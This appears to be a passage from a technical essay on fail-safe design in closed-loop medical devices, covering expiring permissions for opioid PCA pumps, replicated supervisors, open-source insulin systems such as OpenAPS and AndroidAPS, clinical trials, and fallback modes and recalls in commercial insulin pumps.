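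A model checker also can't handle much of a pump's behaviour. In a related project with the FDA, Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges and Research Directions in Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to verify the control software of a generic PCA pump against 97 safety requirements. The model checker, UPPAAL, could check only 20 of them, because the rest were too vague or fell outside the model's scope. One vague requirement was that interruptions at low flow be "minimal", with neither "low flow" nor "minimal" defined. Most of those outside the model's scope concerned functions such as estimating how much drug remained, which engineers had to test on the finished pump.

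### Permission that expires

The revised design replaces the start and stop commands with an expiring command, which permits the pump to run for a set time. The pump counts down that time itself and stops if no new permission arrives before it runs out, whether because a cable was cut, the supervisor crashed or the oximeter stopped sending readings.

Feng and colleagues call each permission a ticket. It limits how long the pump may deliver the basal rate and boluses before the patient could be pushed into respiratory distress. Lee and colleagues describe how the supervisor calculates the time while the system is running, from the difference between the patient's current drug level and a safety limit. In its simplest form, the calculation is

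permitted time = (safety limit − current drug level) / fastest possible rise

The fastest rise has to include every bolus the pump would allow. A cautious calculation also assumes the body clears none of the drug during the permitted time. In another invented example, a patient has an estimated 6 mg of opioid in the body, and the pump can add at most 0.2 mg per minute. With a safety limit of 10 mg, the pump may run for 20 minutes. If the most sensitive patient in the model can tolerate only 7 mg, a worst-case design allows 5 minutes.

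Frequent renewal keeps a brief network fault from interrupting pain relief. If the supervisor renews a five-minute permission every ten seconds, the pump stops only after about 30 renewals in a row fail to arrive. A longer permission tolerates longer faults, but the supervisor can grant it only when the patient's drug level is further below the limit. As the drug level approaches the limit, the permissions become shorter, so shorter network faults can stop the pump.

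Lee and colleagues mention a maximum dose as an alternative to a maximum time. On a pump with a button, a dose limit would let a patient who rarely presses the button go longer without renewal. A time limit has to be set as if the patient will request every available bolus, so permission may expire while most of the permitted drug is unused.

The calculation has a weakness, because the supervisor estimates the drug level rather than measuring it. If the syringe contains five times the stated concentration, both the current level and the fastest rise will be too low, and the permission will be too long. The oximeter can still reveal the overdose through its effect on breathing. The two protections therefore cover different failures:

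| What goes wrong | Pump that waits for a stop command | Pump with expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Network fails | Runs on | Stops when the permission lapses |
| Supervisor crashes | Runs on | Stops when the permission lapses |
| Wrong drug concentration, everything else working | Stops once saturation falls | Stops once saturation falls |
| Wrong drug concentration and the network fails | Runs on | Stops when the permission lapses, perhaps too late |
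| Oximeter shows a normal value when the true value is low | Runs on | Runs on while the calculated drug level stays below the limit |

A supervisor that is running but wrong can keep renewing the permission, though it cannot raise the dose. Feng and colleagues argue that if the pump handles tickets correctly, a mistaken ticket leaves the patient no worse off than with an ordinary PCA pump, which would run at the same rate. This argument would not hold for a system that sets the dose, such as an automated insulin controller.

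Feng and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that the whole system is at least as safe as a stand-alone pump with respect to overdose. Their argument is weakest on staff behavior. With automatic protection in place, nurses may check the patient less often or prescribe more aggressively. If the protection then failed silently, the patient could be worse off than one watched closely on an ordinary pump. Feng and colleagues rely on training and a new alarm for failures of the closed loop. The alarm seems more dependable, since staff who rarely see the system fail have little reason to keep checking it.

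A stopped pump also needs a rule for starting again. *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), a specification for an open PCA pump, has one use case for a hazard that the connected system detects and another for resuming afterward. The rule could reasonably depend on why the pump stopped. After a network fault, a new permission based on fresh, normal readings is evidence that the fault has cleared. After signs of an overdose, a nurse should examine the patient and check the drug and settings before the pump restarts, because a drug loaded at the wrong concentration would still be in the pump after the patient's oxygen saturation recovered.

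### Lists of commands ending in a fail-safe mode

With a ticket, the pump either runs or stops. Kim, Sun and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed a more general scheme in *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices* (2010). In each cycle, the supervisor sends every device a list of modes instead of a single command. The first mode is for the current cycle, and the others are for later cycles if no new list arrives.

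Each time a message is lost, the device moves to the next entry on its most recent list of modes. The last entry is its network-fail-safe mode, where it stays until it receives a valid new list. For an opioid pump, a list might allow boluses and the basal rate at first, then only the basal rate, and finally no drug. With five entries and a 200-millisecond cycle, the pump would reach the final mode 0.8 seconds after its last message. A real list for pain relief would need more entries or slower cycles.

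Kim and colleagues' own example is laser surgery on the airway, where the laser can start a fire if the oxygen supply is still on. The devices need different fail-safe modes because the laser can switch off, but the oxygen supply cannot stay off indefinitely while the patient has to breathe. The laser must also be off before the oxygen returns.

The supervisor prepares each list in three stages. Its main program, written as if the network were perfect, produces the first version. A second layer adds the steps leading to the fail-safe mode, using only mode changes that the device permits. A final filter checks that the lists remain safe if the network fails. Each device also reports its current mode, because the supervisor may have no confirmation that the device received the last list.

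Zhao and Yang (2017), in *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, point out that a danger remains if one device receives a new list while another misses it and continues with the old one. If the new lists turn on the laser and turn off the oxygen in the same cycle, the laser could fire while the oxygen is still flowing. They propose turning off the oxygen one or two cycles earlier and activating the laser only after the supervisor has received confirmation. This adds some delay, but the two messages no longer have to arrive together.

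### A supervisor that may be faulty

Expiring permissions and command lists protect against a supervisor that stops sending commands. Kim and colleagues assume that any commands the supervisor does send are the right ones. Zhao and Yang drop that assumption, because a hardware fault or an attacker could make the supervisor send harmful commands on time and in the correct format.

They replace the single supervisor with several copies, known as replicas. To tolerate f faulty replicas, the system needs 3f + 1 of them, so four replicas can tolerate one fault. Each cycle then works as follows:

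1. Every device sends a digitally signed report of its state to all the replicas.
2. The replicas exchange the reports that they have received, so that a report lost on its way to one replica can reach it through another.
3. A replica that has reports from every device calculates the new command lists and sends them out.
4. A device accepts a list only after receiving matching versions from at least f + 1 replicas.

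If at most f replicas are faulty, at least one of the f + 1 matching lists must come from a healthy replica. A faulty replica cannot forge the devices' reports because it lacks their signatures. If too few matching lists arrive, the device keeps following its old list towards the fail-safe mode.

The exchange in step 2 adds a worst-case delay of (3f + 3 + n) × D_p + 2 × D_n, where f is the number of faults tolerated, n the number of devices, D_p the time to sign or verify a message, and D_n the time to deliver one. Zhao and Yang assume ten devices, 2 milliseconds for D_p and 10 milliseconds for D_n. With one tolerated fault, the extra delay is 52 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 3.8 seconds of the opioid system. These delays are calculated, and a hospital network may be slower.

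The replicas are identical, so they share any software error, and the pump accepts their wrong lists because the lists match. The scheme also fails if the oximeter is faulty, because its signature proves where a reading came from but not that the reading is correct.

Zhao and Yang also rely on each replica calculating its commands only from the current cycle's reports. But the permitted time for an opioid depends on how much the patient has received over the preceding hours. Either the pump would have to include that history in its reports, or the replicas would have to store it and keep their records identical.

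### False alarms, extra oxygen and unusual patients

A finger clip can slip, and movement or cold hands can disturb its readings. If the supervisor stops the opioid each time this happens, patients lose pain relief even though they were not in danger. Lee and colleagues report that threshold alarms in hospitals are often false and that tired staff ignore them or turn them off. Staff who have to restart a pump repeatedly would have a similar reason to disconnect the supervisor.

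Combining several measurements helps reduce false alarms. For patients recovering from coronary bypass surgery, Lee and colleagues built an alarm that used heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate, with rules that nurses helped write. It produced 57% fewer false alarms and did not suppress any true ones. However, the alarm did not control a pump, and a pump that stopped for the remaining 43% of false alarms could still interrupt pain relief quite often.

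The supervisor could also act only after saturation has stayed low for a short period. Waiting 10 seconds would raise the total delay from 3.8 to 13.8 seconds. The invented patient with 41 seconds to spare would still be safe, but one who deteriorated four times as fast would not.

Extra oxygen causes the opposite problem, because it can keep saturation normal while breathing fails. The alveolar gas equation, a standard formula in respiratory physiology, shows why. At sea level, the oxygen pressure in the lungs is approximately

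oxygen pressure = 713 × oxygen fraction − carbon dioxide pressure / 0.8

with pressures in millimetres of mercury. A healthy person breathing air, which is 21% oxygen, has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 and an oxygen pressure of about 100. If an opioid halves the effective breathing, carbon dioxide eventually rises to about 80. The oxygen pressure then falls to about 50, low enough for an oximeter to show a clear drop. If the same patient is breathing 30% oxygen, the pressure is still about 114 and the saturation looks normal.

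A patient receiving extra oxygen can stay out of the alarming region even when carbon dioxide has doubled. The supervisor then keeps renewing the permission, and only the calculated drug level can make it stop renewing. If the drug concentration in the pump is also wrong, neither protection works in time. This situation is common in PCA because patients often receive extra oxygen after surgery, and it is probably the most serious weakness of a design that relies on an oximeter. A sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide would measure breathing more directly. Mangharam and Pappas list combining sensors as future work, to make detection faster and more reliable.

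The proofs also depend on the range of patients in the model. Someone with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly pauses at night, may have low oxygen saturation without an overdose. A long-term opioid user may need a dose far above the safety limit, while a frail patient may stop breathing well below it. Designing for the most sensitive patient protects the frail one but gives others frequent stops and too little pain relief. The supervisor could adjust the limit using facts such as weight, as Mangharam and Pappas suggest for t_crit, if someone enters those facts correctly. More detailed models exist, but Lee and colleagues consider them too complex for this kind of analysis.

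The evidence for the design comes from models and demonstrations rather than patient outcomes. The system won first place among the scientific exhibits at the American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2007 annual meeting, according to a poster by Pajic and colleagues. The Pennsylvania group later ran a version with both real and simulated devices, and *How to reliably integrate medical devices over wireless* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2012) demonstrated a prototype of the command lists. *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) reported that closed loops built from networked devices had not yet reached mainstream practice. A trial would need to measure pain and unnecessary stops as well as overdoses, because a pump that stopped too readily would look very safe if overdoses were the only outcome.

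## Open-source insulin systems whose commands expire

An opioid pump can stop when its permission lapses, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS are open-source systems that turn an ordinary insulin pump into a closed loop. When one of their basal-rate commands expires, the pump returns to the rate the patient had already programmed.

According to *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*, a group of patients and caregivers built a closed-loop insulin system in 2014 and published the blueprints online. By 2021, OpenAPS counted thousands of users and millions of hours of use. The controller runs on a phone or a small computer outside the pump, so it can crash, lose its radio link or end up in another room.

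### Basal and bolus insulin

An insulin pump supplies basal insulin continuously, at rates set by a stored daily schedule. A bolus is a larger dose delivered at once, usually to cover a meal or bring down high glucose.

The pumps also accept a temporary basal rate, which replaces the scheduled rate for a set time. The pump times this itself and then returns to the schedule, so open-source systems can use the temporary rate as a command that expires. According to LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, which documents Loop's dosing rules, every temporary rate is set for 30 minutes, and Loop can replace it every five minutes as new glucose readings arrive.

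### How the original algorithm chooses a rate

OpenAPS's first algorithm, oref0, estimates where glucose will end up once the insulin already delivered has acted:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)

Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Insulin on board is the insulin still active in the body, counted relative to the scheduled basal rate, so it can become negative after the patient has received less insulin than scheduled.

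If the eventual glucose is above the target, the algorithm calculates the extra insulin needed to bring it down and spreads that amount over 30 minutes. In LoopKit's example of the same calculation in Loop, a patient with an eventual glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 100 mg/dL and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit needs 2 extra units. Delivering them in half an hour takes 4 units per hour, which Loop adds to the scheduled 1 unit per hour to give a temporary rate of 5 units per hour.

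OpenAPS chooses each rate to give the patient the best chance of staying in range if the pump runs that rate to the end and then returns to the schedule, with no further action from anyone. Each command must therefore be acceptable as the last one the pump receives. The controller cancels a rate early if new readings show that it would overcorrect, but it chooses the rate without relying on that cancellation reaching the pump.

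When glucose is well below the target range (by default, more than 30 mg/dL below) and not rising, oref0 keeps issuing 30-minute commands for zero insulin. If the controller loses contact while the patient's glucose is low, the last command expires and the pump resumes the scheduled rate within half an hour, whether or not the patient has recovered. This prevents a long interruption of insulin, but it can restart the insulin too early.

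### Why it could not give boluses

Insulin pumps limit the size of a single bolus but, as OpenAPS points out, generally not how often they deliver one. A software error that kept repeating a bolus command could therefore give a lethal amount, whereas repeating a basal command only extends the same rate. A faulty program that commanded a 1-unit bolus every five minutes would deliver 12 units an hour, but one that set a basal rate of 3 units per hour every five minutes would still deliver 3 units an hour.

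The designers also wanted the patient to be able to counter the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. OpenAPS therefore caps a temporary rate at the lowest of three values:

- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump
- three times the highest basal rate in the patient's daily schedule
- four times the basal rate scheduled for the current time

With this cap, oref0 cannot replace mealtime boluses, so patients still give those themselves. After a bolus, the algorithm mostly leaves the basal rate unchanged for a while, because otherwise it might cut insulin before the meal has raised glucose. It still adjusts the rate if glucose drops below the low threshold, falls faster than expected or stays high after the meal.

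### Missing and conflicting data

Oref0 returns to the scheduled rate when it lacks necessary data or when the data conflict. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and rising, but the patient has 1.5 units of insulin on board and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. The formula predicts a glucose of 35 mg/dL, which would call for less insulin. But the rise suggests the patient may need more, perhaps because of a meal that nobody entered. The algorithm cancels any temporary rate and waits for further readings.

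tmecklem's *Determine Basal*, a copy of the code from August 2017, handles an invalid sensor reading unevenly. It replaces a high temporary rate with the scheduled rate for 30 minutes but leaves a low one running. This is a sensible bias, since extra insulin at an unknown glucose level is usually more dangerous than half an hour with too little.

Loop lets the current temporary rate run out before returning to the schedule, so a high rate can continue for up to 30 minutes after the data stop. This is simpler, but it depends more on Loop having chosen a rate that was safe to run for its full duration.

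AndroidAPS, an Android app that uses the OpenAPS algorithms, also puts a time limit on its advice to users. In open-loop mode, the app suggests a temporary rate and the user decides whether to send it to the pump. According to AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, the app will not send a suggestion that is more than about nine minutes old. Without that limit, a user who checked the phone an hour later could approve a dose based on an outdated glucose reading.

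### A controller that stops and a controller that is wrong

If a patient's scheduled rate is now 1.0 unit per hour and the highest rate during the day is 1.2, then three times the highest rate is 3.6 and four times the current rate is 4.0. The cap is the lower figure, 3.6 units per hour, provided the maximum set on the pump is no lower. This example also assumes that one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and that the scheduled rate alone would keep glucose steady.

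If the controller sets 3.6 units per hour and then crashes, the pump delivers 1.8 units over the next 30 minutes. The schedule would have supplied 0.5 units anyway, so the excess is 1.3 units, enough to lower glucose by about 65 mg/dL. A patient who started at 180 mg/dL would end up near 115, which is within the usual target range. The same excess would be dangerous for a patient who started at 110, but a correctly working controller would not normally have set such a high rate at that level.

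If the controller instead keeps running with an error and renews the command for four hours, the excess is 2.6 units per hour, or 10.4 units in total. By the formula, that would lower glucose by 520 mg/dL, far more than anyone's glucose can safely fall. An excess of 2.2 units is enough to lower glucose from 180 to 70 mg/dL, and the pump delivers that in about 51 minutes. Because insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, the patient may not notice the fall until the pump has delivered much more.

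Expiry does not help here, but OpenAPS argues that the patient can completely prevent harm from the worst malfunction by eating. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, the patient needs to eat an extra 26 grams for every hour the faulty rate runs. Someone who is awake and notices the problem can manage that, but the argument is much weaker for someone who is asleep.

### Which part enforces each limit

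OpenAPS also caps the insulin delivery rate and the insulin on board, which limits the harm a controller error can do. How well these caps protect the patient depends partly on whether the pump or the controller enforces them.

| Limit | Enforced by | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute expiry | Pump | The controller renews a wrong command |
| Maximum temporary rate set on the pump | Pump | A wrong rate below the maximum continues for hours |
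| Three and four times the scheduled rates | Controller | A software error skips or miscalculates the cap |
| Maximum insulin on board | Controller | The controller has a wrong record of delivered insulin |

The pump ignores any command above its own maximum, even if the controller's software has failed completely, but the user has to choose that maximum carefully. If the patient in the example had set it to 6 units per hour, a software error that skipped the controller's cap could make the pump deliver 5 units per hour too much, or 20 units over four hours. Setting the pump's maximum to 3.6 would match the controller's current cap. But if the scheduled rate fell to 0.5 at night, the controller's cap would drop to 2.0 while the pump would still accept 3.6.

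The insulin-on-board limit restricts how long an error can continue as well as the rate. In oref0, it caps how much insulin the controller may add beyond the patient's own boluses. The default is zero, so a new installation can reduce insulin and later replace what it withheld, but cannot add more than that. With a limit of 3 units, a controller running at the capped rate in the example would have to stop adding insulin after about 70 minutes, or somewhat later because some of the insulin wears off. The limit still works when the glucose reading is wrong, since the controller calculates insulin on board from the pump's history. It does not limit the total over a night, because the controller may replace insulin as it wears off.

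AndroidAPS adds upper limits that users' settings cannot exceed, and these have risen over time. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, from an older version, lists a maximum of 12 units of insulin on board for an adult, while the newer documentation lists 22. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, 22 units correspond to a drop of 1,100 mg/dL. Such a limit may catch a typing error, but the patient's own lower setting has to provide most of the protection.

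AndroidAPS's *Accu-Chek Combo Tips for basic usage* advises users of that pump to set the phone to sound an alarm after 31 minutes without contact. By then, any 30-minute temporary rate has ended and the pump is back on its schedule, so the user has more time to find the fault. The alarm does not sound when someone leaves the phone on a desk for a few minutes.

*DiabAgent* (2026) adds a second controller to this arrangement. The OpenAPS core adjusts the basal rate as readings arrive, but a temporary rate set by an AI agent takes priority until it expires or is cancelled. If the agent stops working, control returns to a working closed loop, which is a better default therapy than a fixed schedule. However, the core can't correct the agent's rate while it is running, so a single mistake by the agent can last as long as the command does.

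### Adding small automatic boluses

Temporary basal rates respond slowly to a meal because the cap spreads the extra insulin over time. The later algorithm, oref1, therefore gives small automatic doses that OpenAPS calls supermicroboluses. These doses bring back the risk of repeated bolus commands, and they cannot expire once given.

OpenAPS reduces the risk by withholding basal insulin in advance. A dose involves these steps:

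1. The controller checks how much insulin is left in the pump's reservoir and reads the full record of recent doses.
2. It calculates the insulin that the patient needs and how long a basal rate of zero would have to last to bring glucose back into range if the meal stopped being absorbed.
3. It sets the zero rate, if one is needed, and confirms that the pump is running it for the right time.
4. It checks the reservoir again and confirms that the pump is not already giving a bolus.
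5. It gives no more than a third of the required insulin.

If the patient needs 1.5 units, the first dose is at most 0.5. If the scheduled rate is 1.0 unit per hour, setting it to zero for 30 minutes withholds the same amount. If the controller then loses contact, the pump keeps running the zero rate rather than a high one. The likely result of a lost connection is now high glucose after the meal, and OpenAPS notes that the patient may have to finish the dose by hand.

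The reservoir checks guard against giving an outdated dose twice, or giving one just after another controller has done so. Some users run two controllers, which could both pass the checks at nearly the same moment. Each would then give a third of the insulin needed, for a total of only two thirds. Before giving a bolus on the Combo pump, AndroidAPS similarly reads the pump's record and aborts the bolus if the record has changed since the dose was calculated.

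A limit of a third mostly slows the delivery. The controller recalculates every five minutes, so if its estimate of the total need stays the same, it gives a third of what remains each time. After three doses the patient has received about 70% of the estimate, and after six about 91%. If the estimate is wrong, the delay allows time for the error to show up in new readings, but if it doesn't show up, the limit does not prevent the full dose.

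Later versions are less cautious on this point. OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)* allows each dose to be up to half the required insulin, but no more than 30 minutes of basal insulin or the room left under the insulin-on-board limit. Two simultaneous doses of half the required insulin would use up the whole estimate and leave no margin. If someone needs 1.5 units and has a basal rate of 1.0 unit per hour, though, the 30-minute limit keeps each dose to 0.5 units. AndroidAPS lets users raise the 30-minute limit but advises against exceeding 90 minutes, because the algorithm might then be unable to offset a dose by withholding basal insulin. Loop's automatic boluses deliver 40% of the recommended amount by default.

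Oref1, as OpenAPS first described it, gives automatic boluses only for a few hours after a meal and then returns to the older behaviour, for instance while the patient sleeps. AndroidAPS allows them at all times only if the patient uses a sensor that the app classifies as reliable. When it detects duplicate glucose readings, which can mean that a failed sensor is repeating old data, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin but add back only what it withheld earlier. New users must complete a series of objectives to unlock full closed-loop control and, later, automatic boluses.

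### The CREATE trial

The FDA warned against unapproved diabetes devices and algorithms in 2019 after one patient had an accidental insulin overdose, The Hospitalist reports. OpenAPS described its system as safer and more effective than standard pump therapy, but the studies available at the time were mostly small and relied on users' own data. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) provided much better evidence from a randomized trial called CREATE.

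The trial assigned 97 patients in New Zealand, 48 of them children, to one of two treatments for 24 weeks. A modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm was used by 44 patients, and the other 53 used an insulin pump and a glucose sensor without automatic control. Everyone knew which treatment they had. According to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022), only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had used automated insulin delivery before, so the results do not come just from enthusiasts.

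The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks. It rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range per day for the automated group. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that hypoglycaemia did not increase overall.

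Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two patients in the automated group withdrew because of connectivity problems, so the connection failed often enough to matter to some users. The control group then switched to the automated system for a further 24 weeks, again without either complication. Six of these patients withdrew, three of them over hardware problems.

These numbers are too small to establish how rare severe events are. The first 24 weeks gave about 20 patient-years on the automated system. When no events occur, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is approximately three divided by the patient-years, which here is about 15 events per 100 patient-years. Including the continuation lowers the limit to about 5. The trial tested the whole system rather than its expiring commands, and cases where a controller renews a wrong command for hours may be far too rare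 to appear in a study of this size. Dana Lewis, the second author, is one of OpenAPS's developers, which is a possible source of bias, though the glucose results come from sensor data and the difference is large.

### Later studies

In a smaller crossover trial, where each patient tried both treatments, 20 adults used AndroidAPS for four weeks. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, report that it controlled glucose similarly to commercial systems and raised no safety concerns. De Bock also led CREATE.

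*Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a pilot trial in China, tested the approach in hospital patients around the time of surgery, none of whom had type 1 diabetes. Patients on the open-source system spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 61.2% with a conventional pump and sensor. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketosis, and each had five cases of very high glucose. The trial was too small to detect rare events, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of these patients presumably still made some insulin of their own, which would make an interruption in delivery less dangerous than in type 1 diabetes.

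Comparisons with commercial systems give mixed results. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British study in which 30 open-source users had glucose levels in range 78.5% of the time, against 68.2% for 38 users of the Medtronic 670G. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reports little difference between open-source systems and the Tandem t:slim among young people in British Columbia. Patients in both studies were already using their systems, so differences in motivation or skill may have affected the results.

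Complications also seem to be more common in everyday use than the trials suggest. In a Brazilian study, *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, 26% of 50 AndroidAPS users had one or two episodes of ketoacidosis a year, compared with 40% of 10 non-users. The difference was not statistically significant, and ten people are too few for a useful comparison. Still, given the 26% among users, CREATE's rate of zero should not be assumed to be typical of all patients who use these systems at home.

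## Commercial insulin systems that return control to the user

When a command expires, the open-source systems return to the patient's basal schedule. Approved commercial systems can also return to that schedule, but some go through an intermediate stage first. The commercial systems also rely more explicitly on the user, who may have to measure blood glucose with a finger-prick meter, replace a sensor or switch to an insulin pen.

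### The stages of the MiniMed 670G

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G has an automatic mode, called Auto Mode, that adjusts basal insulin from sensor readings. The user still gives the boluses for meals. If the pump has no reading it can rely on, it moves to Safe Basal, a background rate that does not follow the sensor. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* gives the sequence for a lost signal:

1. After more than 5 minutes without a reading, the pump goes to Safe Basal.
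2. After 30 minutes without a reading, it alerts the user.
3. After 90 minutes in Safe Basal, it enters Manual Mode and delivers the basal rates the user has programmed.

A brief interruption therefore needs no action. In a longer one, the user has a little over an hour between the alert and the end of automatic dosing. Someone who sleeps through the alert still receives insulin, first at one fixed rate and then at another.

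The other triggers are less obvious because the pump still has readings, though possibly unreliable ones. Medtronic lists the conditions in the first column below, and the second column gives plausible causes.

| Condition | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Minimum insulin delivery for 2½ hours | The sensor reads too low, or earlier insulin is still acting |
| Maximum insulin delivery for 4 hours | The sensor reads too high, or insulin is not reaching the patient |
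| Signs that the sensor is under-reading | The pump is withholding insulin the patient needs |
| Meter reading at least 35% away from the sensor's | One of the two measurements is wrong |

The two time limits are a crude but useful way to detect a failure without knowing its cause. If the pump has cut insulin for hours and the reading is still low, something in the loop is not working as expected. But the limits are slow. In the earlier OpenAPS example, an excess of 2.6 units an hour became dangerous in under an hour, so a four-hour limit protects against a falsely high reading only if the maximum rate is fairly low.

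Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists two of the alarms that end Auto Mode directly, one for high sensor glucose and one for blocked insulin flow. Safe Basal would not help with a blocked tube, because its fixed rate would not reach the patient either. The user has to clear the blockage and check their glucose.

The later MiniMed 770G kept the 90-minute limit. According to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*, the pump also leaves automatic mode if the user does not clear a message about suspended insulin within four hours.

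### Going back to automatic dosing

The 670G may return to Auto Mode by itself once the original problem is gone, unless an alarm or the user has switched the feature off. This is reasonable after a lost signal, because a new reading shows that the connection works again. It is riskier if the user has taken insulin by other means in the meantime.

Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode* warns users not to use automatic dosing for a period after an injection by syringe or pen, because the pump does not count that insulin. Suppose a blocked tube has let glucose rise to 250 mg/dL, and one unit lowers it by 50. The user injects 3 units, enough to bring it down to 100. If automatic dosing resumes immediately with a target of 110 and no record of the injection, the pump calculates a need for 2.8 more units. Together the two doses could lower glucose by 290 mg/dL, which exceeds the starting level of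 250. The pump would reduce delivery as the readings fell, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered.

FDA's closed-loop guidance would have the pump prompt for such doses, but Medtronic's warning tells users to ask their clinician how long to wait. The warning works only if users remember it after a night of high glucose and alarms.

If an alarm resets the 770G, the user must switch automatic mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up. Medtronic gives no reason on its support page, but most of the rapid-acting insulin given before the reset wears off within five hours, so an incomplete dose history would do much less harm by then.

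### An old basal rate after months of automation

Manual Mode is a good default therapy only if the programmed rates still suit the patient. A closed loop makes outdated rates easy to miss. If someone's insulin needs grow over several months, the controller gives more, glucose stays in range, and nobody has a reason to correct the stored schedule.

A user with a stored rate of 0.8 units per hour who now needs 1.1 would be 2.4 units short after eight hours in Manual Mode, enough to raise glucose by about 120 mg/dL. If the user had instead lost weight and needed only 0.5, the same eight hours would deliver 2.4 units too many, and a starting glucose of 150 would fall towards 30. The overdose is much more urgent, particularly at night.

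One remedy is for the pump to keep its own record of the insulin the patient has been receiving. A patent first filed in December 2015, *System and method for switching between closed loop and open loop control*, describes a pump that stores a default basal profile and tracks insulin on board throughout automatic dosing. When the sensor fails, expires or loses its signal, the pump switches to the stored profile and accounts for the insulin still active. In one version, the pump also updates the profile every hour, day or week.

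Tracking active insulin matters because the patient may have received a large automatic dose minutes before the signal disappeared. But the system in the patent, like OpenAPS, counts insulin on board relative to the stored basal rate, so an out-of-date profile makes this figure wrong too. The user who needs 1.1 units per hour always appears to have surplus insulin, although the extra 0.3 units per hour only cover ordinary needs.

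Updating the profile solves that problem but creates others. If the pump copies the previous day's delivery, the delivery from a day of fever can become the default for the next night. In one version in the patent, the pump ignores periods of lower delivery, so the stored rate can rise but not fall. This guards against learning too low a rate from a sensor that under-reads, but it leaves a person whose needs have dropped with too high a rate. Another version lets lower delivery reduce the stored rate. The patent only describes possible designs and is not evidence that any of them works well in patients.

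It is probably better to average insulin delivery over a week or more and show the user the result, so that a clinician can compare it with the programmed schedule. Using the lower of the two rates would reduce the risk of an overnight overdose, although some patients would wake up with high glucose. A system set up without a basal schedule has no second rate to compare, so its fallback can be no better than its dosing history.

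Tandem's Control-IQ+ software also depends on the programmed schedule. When a user turns it off, the pump follows the active personal profile without automatic adjustment, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). Keeping that profile current is therefore part of keeping the closed loop safe, even if the user doesn't need it for months.

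### How long insulin can stay off

Pumps normally contain only rapid-acting insulin, so a user whose pump stops has no slow-acting dose to fall back on. A simple model gives an idea of the timing. Assume that active insulin halves every hour after delivery stops. (Real insulin follows a more complicated curve, with a delay before its peak.) A patient on a steady 1 unit per hour has about 1.4 units active at any time, and that amount declines as follows:

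| Time without insulin | Share of the usual active insulin left |
|---|---|
| 1½ hours | 35% |
| 2½ hours | 18% |
| 4 hours | 6% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% |

How soon ketones start to build up varies, because illness raises the need for insulin and some patients are more prone to ketoacidosis. Medtronic's limits of 2½ hours at minimum delivery and four hours for an uncleared suspension fall within the period when, according to the model, little insulin remains. These limits are design choices, not measurements of when ketones rise.

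How much time the user has to respond depends on why insulin delivery stopped. If a pump suspends insulin because glucose is falling after a 4-unit bolus, the patient starts with about 5.4 units of active insulin in this model, which takes almost two hours to fall to the usual 1.4. After a blockage, the patient may already be short of insulin when the alarm sounds, so a three-hour stop that would be sensible in the first case can be the beginning of an emergency.

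The right suspension limit also depends on the type of diabetes. In August 2024, the FDA extended its approval of Insulet's SmartAdjust dosing software to type 2 diabetes (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so a suspension limit that is cautious enough for type 1 will be stricter than they need.

### Stops without a fault

A Tandem recall shows the risk of stopping insulin in response to a false alarm. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detect a blockage, or occlusion, in tubing that is clear. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes therapy. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October 2026. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA records, dates the recall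 to 11 November and lists it as Class I, the most serious class.

Stopping the motor during a real blockage doesn't deprive the patient of insulin, because none was arriving anyway. It also keeps pressure from building up in the tube and releasing a burst of insulin when the blockage clears. But if the alarm is false, the stop is the only reason the patient goes without insulin. The pump does not return to a basal rate after a set time, so an alarm at midnight can leave a heavy sleeper without insulin until morning.

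A limited automatic retry might help. The pump could test the tube with a very small fraction of a unit of insulin and, if the pressure stayed normal, resume the basal rate while keeping the alarm on until the user responded. The Therac-25 shows why retries need care, but each of its restarts could deliver thousands of rads, a far greater danger than this test dose. The manufacturer would have to show that the same faulty measurement could not make a blocked tube look clear.

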